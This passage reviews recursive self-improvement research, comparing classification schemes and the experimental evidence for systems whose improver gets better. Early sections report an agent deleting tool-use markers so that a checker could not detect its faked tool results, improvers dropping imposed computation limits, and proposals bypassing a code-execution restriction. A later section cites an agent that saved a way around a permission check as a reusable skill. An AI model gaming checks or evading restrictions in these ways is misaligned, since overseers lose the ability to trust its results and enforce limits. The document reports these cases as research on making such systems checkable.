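A self-improving system does not logically need fixed parts. The theoretical Gödel machine can rewrite even the part that checks its proofs. But there is a strong practical reason to keep the scoring fixed in STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both rely on test scores, and if they could edit the scoring, they could raise their scores without getting better at anything.

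Even fixed scoring code can give wrong results. In an early version of STOP's puzzle, some programs returned answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring code reported an accuracy above 1,000 per cent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a subtler failure when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its agents, whose model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. The researchers' code inserted markers whenever the agent used a tool, and a hidden checker treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from its code, although it had been told not to. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker could no longer detect them. The evidence a checker relies on therefore needs protection as well as the checker itself.

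Limits are also unreliable if the system can edit the text or code that contains them. When Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on computation into the improver's prompt, later versions often dropped them for "simplification". Programs that ignored the limits scored better when nothing else enforced them, so the improver favoured those programs. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvers, 0.42 per cent of GPT-4's proposals appeared to bypass a restriction on running code. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate, which was then 0.46 per cent.

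Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. The drawback is that only people outside the system can correct mistakes in that part. If its tests reward careless code that happens to pass, later agents may become better at writing such code.

### Does a frozen model rule out RSI?

Zelikman and colleagues did not describe STOP as RSI, partly because earlier accounts of RSI assumed that a system could refine every part of its code. A practical argument also supports their view. The model proposes the changes, so a scaffold can help only as far as the model's abilities allow. STOP's failure with GPT-3.5 shows this dependence, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their system is also limited by its model.

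The opposite view is that it only matters whether the improver got better, not which of its parts changed. This is closer to the core of the 2015 definition. Every self-improving program also depends on something it leaves alone. A program that rewrites its own Python code usually leaves the Python interpreter unchanged, but it can still count as self-improving.

A language model is only partly comparable to an interpreter because, unlike an interpreter, it contributes most of the ideas. When the model is frozen, a large part of the improver therefore cannot change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that researchers still dispute whether gains made without retraining come from new strategies or only draw out abilities the model already had. Even if an improver only makes better use of existing abilities, it has still become better at improving.

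Some scaffold improvements also work with other models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent with that model. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored only 1.3 and 1.2 points more than the first agent with the two Claude models, which had not attempted tasks during that run. These scores measure programming, so they do not show directly how well either agent would improve itself with a new model.

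The second view is more convincing. A system with a frozen model can still reach the third level, and retraining the model is not enough to get it there. A frozen model probably does prevent open-ended improvement, but that is a separate condition. An agent might get better at improving its scaffold for ten rounds and then stop because its model cannot produce any better changes. It might start improving again if people gave it a stronger model, but the agent would not have made that change itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could improve their own models by rewriting the code that trains them.

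## How do classifications from 2026 draw the lines?

Most classifications from 2026 keep Yampolskiy's distinction between software that improves itself and software that also gets better at improving itself. They differ on whether a system counts as the second kind whenever it changes the mechanism that improves it, or only when the change makes that mechanism better. Several also record things he left out, such as who checks the changes.

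### "Weak RSI"

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang keep all three levels but call the upper two Weak RSI and Strong RSI. The name "Weak RSI" is misleading because it implies recursion, and nothing at that level is recursive. "Strong RSI" doesn't have this problem, because that level was already recursive.

The name "Weak RSI" also conflicts with the definition of RSI that they take from Yudkowsky. They classify RSI as Strong only if the improvement mechanism has itself improved, so nothing they call Weak RSI meets that definition. Their example of Weak RSI is neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a neural network and keeps the best. The program finds better networks but doesn't get better at searching.

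The confusion matters most when someone wants to know how common RSI is. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang put today's language models at the middle level, Weak RSI, because the models rely on machine learning to get better at tasks. By that reasoning, a spam filter that learns from its users' reports also shows Weak RSI, and nearly every AI system has RSI if the middle level counts. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level, so there would be no convincing case of deployed RSI if only that level counted.

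### A line at the updater

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, sort agents that work with images into four levels. At L0, the agent follows the same plan *W* throughout a task, so *Wₜ* = *W*₀ at every step *t*. At L1, it can revise the plan as it goes:

*Wₜ₊₁* = Φ(*Wₜ*, *oₜ₊₁*, *fₜ*)

Here *o* is what the agent sees, *f* is feedback on its last step, and Φ is the rule for revising plans. An agent looking for a red mug might zoom in when it isn't sure it has found the right one. The revised plan lasts only until the task ends.

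The upper levels concern changes that the agent keeps. Let *Aₖ* be the agent's models and scaffold at stage *k*, *Eₖ* all its experience up to then, and *U* the updater, which is another name for the improver. At L2, the updater stays the same:

*Aₖ₊₁* = *U*₀(*Aₖ*, *Eₖ*)

At L3, the updater changes too:

*Aₖ₊₁* = *Uₖ*(*Aₖ*, *Eₖ*)

*Uₖ₊₁* = Γ(*Uₖ*, *Aₖ*, *Eₖ*)

Γ, the procedure that revises the updater, can be fixed or can also revise itself. Chen and colleagues place several methods at L2 that other researchers describe as RSI, because those methods revise a scaffold or a skill library with a fixed updater.

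The line between L2 and L3 is close to Yampolskiy's, but L3 is easier to reach than his third level because none of the equations requires the new updater to be better than the old one. An agent that damages its updater and then uses the damaged version is still at L3.

If Γ can be fixed, systems whose top layer never improves can also qualify. For example, a van-loading program and a second program that tunes the first one's mutation rate would together reach L3 if the scale covered such programs.

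### Six levels for robots

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, use a scale from L0 to L5. A robot is at L0 if it makes no lasting change from its own experience, or if its changes depend on people stepping in or labelling data. Above that, the level depends on what the robot changed and where its performance rose:

| What the robot changed | Better at the same task | Better at other tasks |
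|---|---|---|
| How it performs tasks | L1 | L3 |
| How it improves | L2 | L4 |

On this scale, a task is a sequence of skills. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, because both need only grasping. Taking a cup from inside a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot also has to open the door. Using familiar skills in a new order also counts as a different task.

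An L4 robot reaches L5 if its revised way of improving is shown to be better than the old one. Both procedures start from the same robot, with the same experience and budget, and the new one must produce the robot that scores higher on other tasks. Neither procedure can read, train on or alter the tests. Zhou and colleagues use the same independent tests to judge changes to the robot's verifier, the part that accepts or rejects updates, because a verifier that judged its own revisions might only learn to satisfy its own standard. The changes must also depend on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or a physics simulator.

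A robot can reach L5 even if its gains shrink. For example, the old procedure might raise its success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and the new one from 60 to 66. The new procedure is still better if it would have taken the original robot from 50 to 63 per cent.

The numbering of the four middle levels is less helpful, because they form a two-by-two grid and a higher number does not always mean more recursion. An L2 robot has changed how it improves, while an L3 robot may never have done so. In the 2015 terms, L3 is weak self-improvement and L2 might be recursive.

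The line between L4 and L5 is also hard to apply. Zhou and colleagues' definition of L4 requires the robot to change how it improves and to get better overall, but the change need not cause the improvement. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, apply the scale to a simulated robot arm and interpret L4 more strictly, requiring the revised procedure to produce better results than the original. They acknowledge that under this reading, with only one accepted revision, L4 and L5 rest on the same comparison and differ only in a safety requirement.

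### Three meanings of L3

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) came out in the same month as Zhou and colleagues' paper and uses a different scale for robots. At L0, a change lasts only for the current attempt. At L1, the robot makes a lasting gain in ability. At L2, a lasting change to the improver affects later learning. At L3, the changed improver has been shown to bring larger gains.

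"L3" therefore means a changed updater to Chen and colleagues, an improver proven to be better to Han and colleagues, and ordinary self-improvement that carries over to new tasks to Zhou and colleagues. Readers can't tell much from a claim that a robot has reached L3 unless it names the scale.

Han and colleagues distinguish more clearly than the others between changing the improver and making it better. Suppose a robot learning to grasp objects detects that it has little data on objects slipping, so it changes how it collects practice data and keeps using the new method. This change counts as L2. It would reach L3 only if the robot learned more with the new method than with the old one, starting from the same state with the same resources.

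A scale by Duan and colleagues makes a similar division within its top level. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the scale's levels as rising with the system's autonomy. A system reaches "Structural L5" if it keeps and reuses changes to its improvement mechanism. "Effective L5" also requires evidence, obtained under comparable budgets and independent assessment, that the system's successors are better.

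### Ladders ordered by component

Some classifications group systems by what they change about themselves. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists hardware, learning, code and goals as the main levels, with around 30 sublevels. Returns diminish at each level, but Turchin argues that gains at different levels could multiply. If each of 30 sublevels brought a 10 per cent gain, performance would rise to 1.1³⁰, or about 17 times the original. A system could therefore improve greatly without recursion, and its place in the 2015 classification would not show this.

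*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) ranks types of self-improvement, starting with revising an answer, followed by changes to memory, skills, prompts and planning, then changes to weights, and finally changes to the improver. It gives each type a typical risk, from low for revising an answer to "high-very high" for changing the improver.

But the component an agent changes is a poor guide to risk. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a skill and earns a high score with it. The agent reuses the skill in later tasks, and a model trained on those tasks may learn the same shortcut. On the component ladder this is a moderate-risk change, but the harm depends on how long the skill lasts and whether anyone checks it before the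 agent reuses it.

### What a second axis adds

Gong and colleagues classify systems on three dimensions: how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the process it runs without outside help. They keep these separate because they "need not increase together". For example, suppose agent A rewrites its own improver but an engineer has to approve every change, while agent B only saves notes about websites but nobody reviews them. A ranks higher on recursion, and B ranks higher on autonomy. With a separate axis for each, one can record both facts without deciding which matters more.

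*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey of 1,250 papers, uses two axes. The first is what improves:

| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| The system's behaviour while in use, including its scaffold | 393 |
| The model, through training on its own data or rewards | 340 |
| The evaluator that decides what counts as better | 318 |
| The process of AI research | 139 |

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who validates a change. A person may review each change, an automatic test may check it while people audit the results, or the system may validate and apply its changes without human review. Nearly all the papers belong in the middle group. The counts are approximate because one person sorted the papers, mostly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts.

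The second axis also helps explain how well self-improvement works. The survey ranks checks from strongest (formal proof) to weakest (a model's opinion of its own work), and reports that demonstrated improvement tends to be stronger where the checks are stronger. This pattern comes from comparing very different studies, not from a controlled experiment, but it fits the contrast between Absolute Zero, which checked answers by running code, and R-Zero, which treated the most common answer as correct and eventually got worse.

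Liu and colleagues ask what improves and who drives the improvement. They write each round as:

*Xₖ₊₁* = *Iₖ*(*Xₖ*; *Fₖ*)

*X* is the thing being changed, *I* is the improver and *F* is the feedback. *X* can be an answer, the model, the scaffold, the agent's environment or the improver itself. The feedback can come from people, the environment or AI judges, or the system can keep revising how it produces feedback. Five targets and four kinds of feedback give 20 combinations. A ladder would have to rank them all, including some that are hard to compare, such as a weight change guided by people and a prompt change guided by an AI judge.

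Liu and colleagues' two axes overlap, although they call them orthogonal. Their improver includes the evaluator of changes, so an agent that rewrites its own evaluator changes its position on both axes. They also arrange the field into seven milestones, from refining answers to recursive self-improvement, with automated feedback as the fifth. This places systems in a single order again, although automating feedback and changing more of the system are different kinds of progress.

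Classifying systems along axes also loses some information. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that a system might improve its answers, then its evaluator, and then its research methods. It would appear in three cells of the grid, with no sign that these were stages in one system's development. The grid also doesn't record whether the evaluator's standard is still the right one.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates lasting changes to a model's state from gains that come from extra computation. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses nine dimensions, which may help a researcher find an untried combination but are too many for a quick description of a system.

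### Three systems compared

The first system is a metamorphic program that rewrites all its code, including its rewriter, and does the same job as before.

The second is an agent that controls a robot arm, edits its own written skills and succeeds more often as a result. Yang and Xu's robot agent is close to this. A language model reads records of failed attempts and proposes new rules and facts for the agent to use. Rules cannot contain numbers, and each fact must cite a measurement the robot made. The system keeps a proposal if the agent then passes at least three more validation attempts and is no less safe.

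The third agent also edits the procedure it uses to edit its skills. In Yang and Xu's system, this means rewriting the instructions that tell the language model how to propose rules and facts. For both agents, an automatic test that the agent cannot edit scores the changes, and people audit the results.

| Scheme | Metamorphic program | Agent that edits its skills | Agent that also edits its procedure |
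|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 classification | Self-modification | Weak self-improvement | Recursive self-improvement, if the new procedure is better |
| Renamed levels | Self-modification | Weak RSI | Strong RSI, if the new procedure is better |
| Visual agents, L0 to L3 | L0, if it counts as an agent | L2 | L3, whether or not the new procedure is better |
| Han and colleagues' robot scale, L0 to L3 | No level | L1 | L2, or L3 with proof that the new procedure is better |
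| Zhou and colleagues' robot scale, L0 to L5 | L0 | L1, or L3 if it gets better at other tasks | L2 or L4, or L5 with independent proof |
| Survey of 1,250 papers | Outside the grid | Behaviour in use, automatic test | Behaviour in use, automatic test |
| What improves and who drives it | Outside the scheme | Scaffold, feedback from the environment | Improver, feedback from the environment |

The schemes differ most on the last agent. If its new procedure is no better than the old one, its skills have still improved, so this counts as weak self-improvement under the 2015 classification. Chen and colleagues' scale leaves it at L3, Han and colleagues' at L2, and Zhou and colleagues' at L2 or L4.

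The survey of 1,250 papers puts both agents in the same cell because its grid has no column for the improver. It mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which has a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which does not. An agent that keeps getting better at improving itself still counts as bounded if it cannot change the evaluator. This distinction differs from Yampolskiy's, but it is useful for safety because a system that rewrites its own standard of success is especially hard to check.

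The 2026 classifications also differ on what counts as changing the procedure. A robot might, for example, use the same program every night to retrain its success detector, a small network that judges whether an attempt worked. Chen and colleagues give a retrained evaluator as an example of a changed updater, so the robot could reach L3 on their scale. Zhou and colleagues treat this kind of retraining as part of running the existing procedure. The second view is more convincing, because under the first, a great deal of ordinary reinforcement learning would count as recursive merely because it trains a reward model.

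### What happened to the first level

Only the 2015 classification and its renamed version have a level that describes the metamorphic program. The newer schemes come mostly from surveys of methods for improving agents, whose scope doesn't include ways of disguising code. These schemes usually require a change to come from experience or feedback, and a metamorphic program uses neither.

They also had to classify changes that disappear when a task ends, such as a revised plan. Chen and colleagues place these at L1, while Han and colleagues place them at L0.

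The newer scales therefore handle lasting but unhelpful changes poorly. A robot that learns a useless skill has no level on Zhou and colleagues' scale, because its lasting change from experience rules out L0 and L1 to L4 all require a gain. It has no level on Han and colleagues' scale either, and on Chen and colleagues' scale it is at L2, the same level as robots that got better. Yet Hu and Tang's experiments showed that unhelpful changes are common.

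### The case for three levels

To apply the simple version, one only has to ask whether the system got better and whether it got better at improving itself. These questions apply to a virus, a sorting program, a robot or a whole laboratory, whereas several of the newer scales depend on definitions made for robots or for agents that work with images. The 2015 names can also be partly understood without a key, unlike a label such as "L3".

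The first level needs a broader definition that covers every lasting change software makes to itself without improving, including harmful changes. Han and colleagues' L2 is also worth borrowing, as a note beside an agent's level rather than a separate level. One could then note that an agent has changed its improver but nobody has tested the result, without classifying the agent as RSI.

The strongest reason to prefer a longer scale is that the three levels leave out facts that matter in practice. A robot that has improved only at lifting one cup is much less useful than one that has improved at housework in general, yet both show weak self-improvement. But a writer can add such facts in words. "Weak self-improvement, confirmed on new tasks by independent tests" is longer than "L3", but readers can understand it without checking which scale the label comes from.

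## Has any system reached the third level?

In July 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that showed recursive self-improvement (RSI), although he credited Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it. He also wrote that scientists had failed to achieve a "sustained" RSI process.

A program can rewrite its improver without making the improver any better. Many recent systems can rewrite their improvers, but few have been tested to see whether the rewritten ones are better.

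### Two early designs

Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis proposed applying genetic programming to itself. Normally, the programmer writes the rules for mutating and recombining programs. Here the rules are themselves programs that evolve, and a rule scores well if it tends to turn existing programs into better ones. The rules might come to include the parcel-swapping rule that the van-loading program lacked. The same method can then evolve the rules that alter these rules.

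The design would meet the core condition for RSI if each generation of rules were better at producing the next. Yampolskiy describes the design but reports no results from it.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed the success-story algorithm in the 1990s. It works with a program that chooses its instructions at random, according to a table of probabilities. Most instructions act on the task, but some change the table, so the program can alter both how it behaves and how it will alter itself later. The algorithm saves the old probabilities so it can undo any change.

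At certain moments, it checks whether the program has earned reward faster since each surviving change than since the one before. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward by time *t*, and the surviving changes happened at times *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the condition is:

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₁))/(*t* − *v*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₂))/(*t* − *v*₂) < …

If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again. Suppose a program earns 100 points in its first 100 hours, then makes change A and earns 200 in the next 100 hours, then makes change B and earns 150 in the 100 hours after that. Its average is 1.5 points an hour over its whole life, 1.75 since A and 1.5 since B. The program has done worse since B than since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because the average since A is higher than the lifetime average.

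This check credits a change with everything it leads to. If A earned nothing directly but helped the program find better changes later, the average since A would still rise. However, the check compares different periods, not different programs under the same conditions. If the tasks got easier at hour 200, a useless change made then could survive.

The success-story algorithm allows a program to improve the way it improves itself, but rising rewards don't show that this happened. Yampolskiy says the method could already solve complex tasks, but that is evidence of skill at those tasks, not of better self-improvement. The rule for checking and undoing changes also stays fixed.

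### How to test an improver

The test suggested for the accounts agent, in which the old and new improvers get the same start and the same budget, works for any system. If *S* is the starting system, *U*(*S*) is what an improver makes of it within the budget, and *J* is the score on held-out tasks, the new improver's advantage is:

Δ*G* = *J*(*U*_new(*S*)) − *J*(*U*_old(*S*))

Han and colleagues describe two versions of this test for robots. In one, both improvers receive the same recorded experience, which shows how well each uses it. In the other, each improver gathers its own experience within the same limits, which also tests how well it chooses what to try. They recommend freezing both improvers before the final comparison and, where possible, repeating the comparison with several starting systems, since an improver might work well with only one of them.

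*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 26 studies that claimed a better improver and found that only four compared the old and new improvers from the same starting point with matched budgets. Another three used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets matched.

A common alternative is to run the whole process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers tested it this way. The comparison shows whether allowing changes helped over the whole run. But the two improvers are soon working on different systems, so a later gain may come from a better improver or from a system that happens to be easier to improve.

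### A better improver in an unfamiliar field

*Hyperagents* includes something close to an equal-start test. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that rewrites the program, including itself. The language model behind both parts is frozen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first let hyperagents improve at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then tested the rewriting part on a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

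To compute their measure, improvement@*k*, a fixed improver starts with one agent and produces up to *k* new agents from it and its descendants. Improvement@*k* is the test score of the new agent that does best on a validation set, minus the starting agent's test score. In the main test *k* was 50, and the score was the fraction of solutions that the agent graded the same as human experts did.

| What the hyperagent brought from its earlier jobs | Median improvement@50 over five runs |
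|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the part that does tasks | 0.10 |
| Only the part that rewrites the program | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

The first and third rows start with the same task-solving part and allow the same number of attempts, so only the improver differs. The improver had gained general tools during earlier tasks, including a log of scores and a memory of which changes had worked. This is good evidence that it got better, and that the improvement wasn't limited to the tasks it had already worked on.

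The size of the gap is less informative. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because its language model knew no mathematics, so much of the 0.62 may have come from fixing the format. The measure also counts attempts without accounting for the computation each one uses.

In a longer test of 200 attempts, the hyperagents could keep changing themselves. Those with earlier experience reached a median score of 0.64, and those without it reached 0.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experienced hyperagents had a head start, but their experience may not have raised their final scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

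Making the improver editable gave no clear advantage in programming either. On the 50 exercises used during the search, hyperagents improved from 14 to 34 per cent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, which proposes changes in a fixed way, had improved from 14 to 38 per cent. A coding agent edits itself by programming, so getting better at programming can also make it better at editing itself.

### A better improver with shrinking gains

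In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on MetaRSI-v1, which can improve a language model by writing training data, editing the scaffold or training the weights. A scheduling agent chooses what to do next and can order a rewrite of the instructions for proposing each kind of change. At the end of each round, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions. The model being improved, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays all these roles, so no stronger model supplies ideas.

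After one term, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one and the updated improver on the other, each with the same budget. On held-out tasks from four benchmarks in programming, science and mathematics, the original improver added an average of 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. The updated improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

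This is the clearest evidence here that a system's improver got better. The computation used to revise the improver came out of a separate budget, though, so the extra 2.3 points may not have been worth that computation. The updated improver also worked on the same four benchmarks in both terms, so unlike the hyperagents, it wasn't tested on whether its new skill carried over to another field.

Tan and colleagues continued both versions for five terms:

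| Term | Gain with the original improver | Gain with the updated improver |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before the two separate | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The updated improver gained more in the later terms, even though its system had less left to gain. But its gains fell by about 80 per cent between the second term and the fifth. The average score had risen from about 40 per cent to 66 per cent, so the system still had tasks left to get right. In the toy model of RSI, gains also fall when the improver's skill grows more slowly than the remaining opportunity shrinks.

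Tan and colleagues argue that such a system is an amplifier that can bring out and rearrange abilities the model already has. Any knowledge the model lacks has to come from outside, such as from a document, an experiment or a person. If they are right, the gains could not continue indefinitely without new information, however good the system was at improving. The agent that revises the scheduler also never changes, so the system still has a fixed top layer.

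The two improvers had an equal start only in the second term. From the third term onwards, they were working on different systems. The experiment therefore shows one step from a worse improver to a better one, but not whether the improver in the fourth term was better than the one in the third.

### When the agent gets better but the improver may not

An agent can improve a great deal without any sign of a better improver. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. The agent improves other programs, such as one that trains a machine-learning model. Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

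The gains carried over to four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites, where the final agent matched or beat a research agent that people had developed over two years. One useful change was to its search method, which now kept several different approaches going instead of always building on the best solution so far.

The same human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. By that definition, the van-loading program is also recursive, since each accepted load is the starting point for the next. Under the 2015 classification, the eight-day run was weak self-improvement at most, because the agent doing the rewriting never changed.

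Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 rounds rewrite a copy of itself and, for comparison, had the human-built agent rewrite another copy. Each did three runs of 50 rounds, and the average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent's average came close to its final level after about 20 rounds, versus about 40 for the human-built agent's, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion about speed or final quality.

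The improver may have improved even though it tied with the human-built agent. The original agent, which was much simpler, might have done far worse in the same role, but Srikanth and colleagues didn't test it there. The grades also came from the tasks used to select the rewrites. The researchers say that repeating the test with more runs and outside benchmarks would be too expensive.

Yang and Xu found a similar pattern with their simulated robot arm, whose agent learns written rules and facts while its language model stays frozen. The agent passed 42 of 99 held-out episodes with its starting scaffold, and 60 to 84 with the scaffolds it kept from five improvement runs.

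The system had mainly learned to do more with each call to its language model. The agent could make only 14 calls in each episode, and the better scaffolds had it combine a whole sequence of movements into one call. With a limit of 20 calls, the gains from three scaffolds fell from 35–42 episodes to 15–21. One of the three reduced a different language model's passes from 21 to 13.

Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the instructions it uses to propose rules. At first it filled them with advice about operating this particular robot, and none of the three rewrites did better than the original. The researchers added a requirement that the instructions apply to any robot. In the next attempt, the system accepted one rewrite. They tested it by giving the original and rewritten procedures three new runs each, all from the starting scaffold:

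| Procedure | Episodes passed after each run, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| Original | 42, 82, 42 |
| Rewritten | 79, 84, 66 |

The rewritten procedure improved the agent in all three runs. The original left the starting scaffold unchanged in two of its three runs, but did about as well as the rewritten one in the third. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and three of these give the rewritten procedure a total at least as high as the one observed. If the procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large in the rewritten one's favour would turn up 15 per cent of the time. On a second set of held-out tasks, the figure was 10 per cent. Even if every score from the rewritten procedure had been higher than every score from the original, the probability would have been 5 per cent, so three runs each could not have given very strong evidence. With five runs each,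 it would have been 1 in 252.

The rewritten procedure also failed a safety condition that Yang and Xu had set in advance. The robot touched the table in two episodes with one of the new procedure's scaffolds, but never with the original procedure's scaffolds. Two contacts are too few to show that the new procedure is less safe, and agents with the starting scaffold had fewer chances to hit anything because they ran out of calls more often. The contacts still resulted from a real weakness, because the agent could not tell how close the gripper was to the table. Part of the gripper hangs 12 mm below the point whose position the robot's tools report.

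### Claims of sustained improvement

Some newer work claims recursive improvement because gains continued over several rounds. In *The Trinity* (2026), agents that work with text and images raised their average score on benchmarks outside training from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds. The first round accounted for 15.6 of those 22 points. These gains are large, but a fixed improver could produce the same pattern of scores.

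*RSI-Env* (2026) reports gains that did not shrink over two steps. An agent first edited its scaffold, which raised its score on a test of factual questions from 82 to 85 per cent. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train its model, which raised the score to 88. The edited agent made the second improvement itself, so this is closer to recursion than a series of changes by an outside program. However, the original agent might have written equally good examples. The second 3-point gain is also weak evidence that the improver got better, because the agent changed its scaffold the first time and its weights the second. In other experiments, *RSI-Env* found that stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results.

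### How convincing is the evidence?

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the third level. Later evidence does not overturn this judgment, because MetaRSI-v1 and the other systems described here are research projects, not deployed products. But it weakens the case that nobody has built a program that improves its own improver. The evidence for robots is thinner. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review from October 2026, found that the physical studies it covered had not yet isolated any gains due to recursion.

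The answer also depends on which of the separate conditions for RSI one applies:

| System | Did the improver get better? | Did it replace its whole algorithm repeatedly? | Did the gains stop shrinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Yes, in one equal-start test | It could rewrite all the agent's code, but not the model or the way of choosing agents | Not shown |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Yes, in one equal-start test | No, each kind of change had fixed limits | No |
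| AIDE² | Not established | It replaced the agent's search method, but a separate agent made the changes | Not shown |
| Robot agent | Perhaps, but the difference could be due to chance | No, it changed only written instructions | No, most of the gain came from the first one or two changes |

None of these experiments shows open-ended improvement. All of them ran for a limited time on tasks that people had chosen.

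The hyperagents and MetaRSI-v1 have taken a step into the third level if only the core condition counts, as STOP arguably did in 2023. Their shrinking gains don't rule this out, because gains can shrink even as the improver gets better if the problems get harder. None of them meets Yampolskiy's fuller description, which also includes repeated replacement of the algorithm and an escape from diminishing returns.

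One better improver is also weak evidence that the process repeats. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can keep producing better agents while using a fixed method to update them. Evidence from whole laboratories can't settle the question, because nobody can rerun a laboratory's year with its old models, but the experiment is possible with a small system. MetaRSI-v1's developers, for example, could copy the system again after the second term and give the copies to the second and third improvers. If the third improved its copy more, and a fourth later beat the third in the same way, that would show the system was repeatedly getting better at improving itself, even if each gain in its test scores was smaller than the last.
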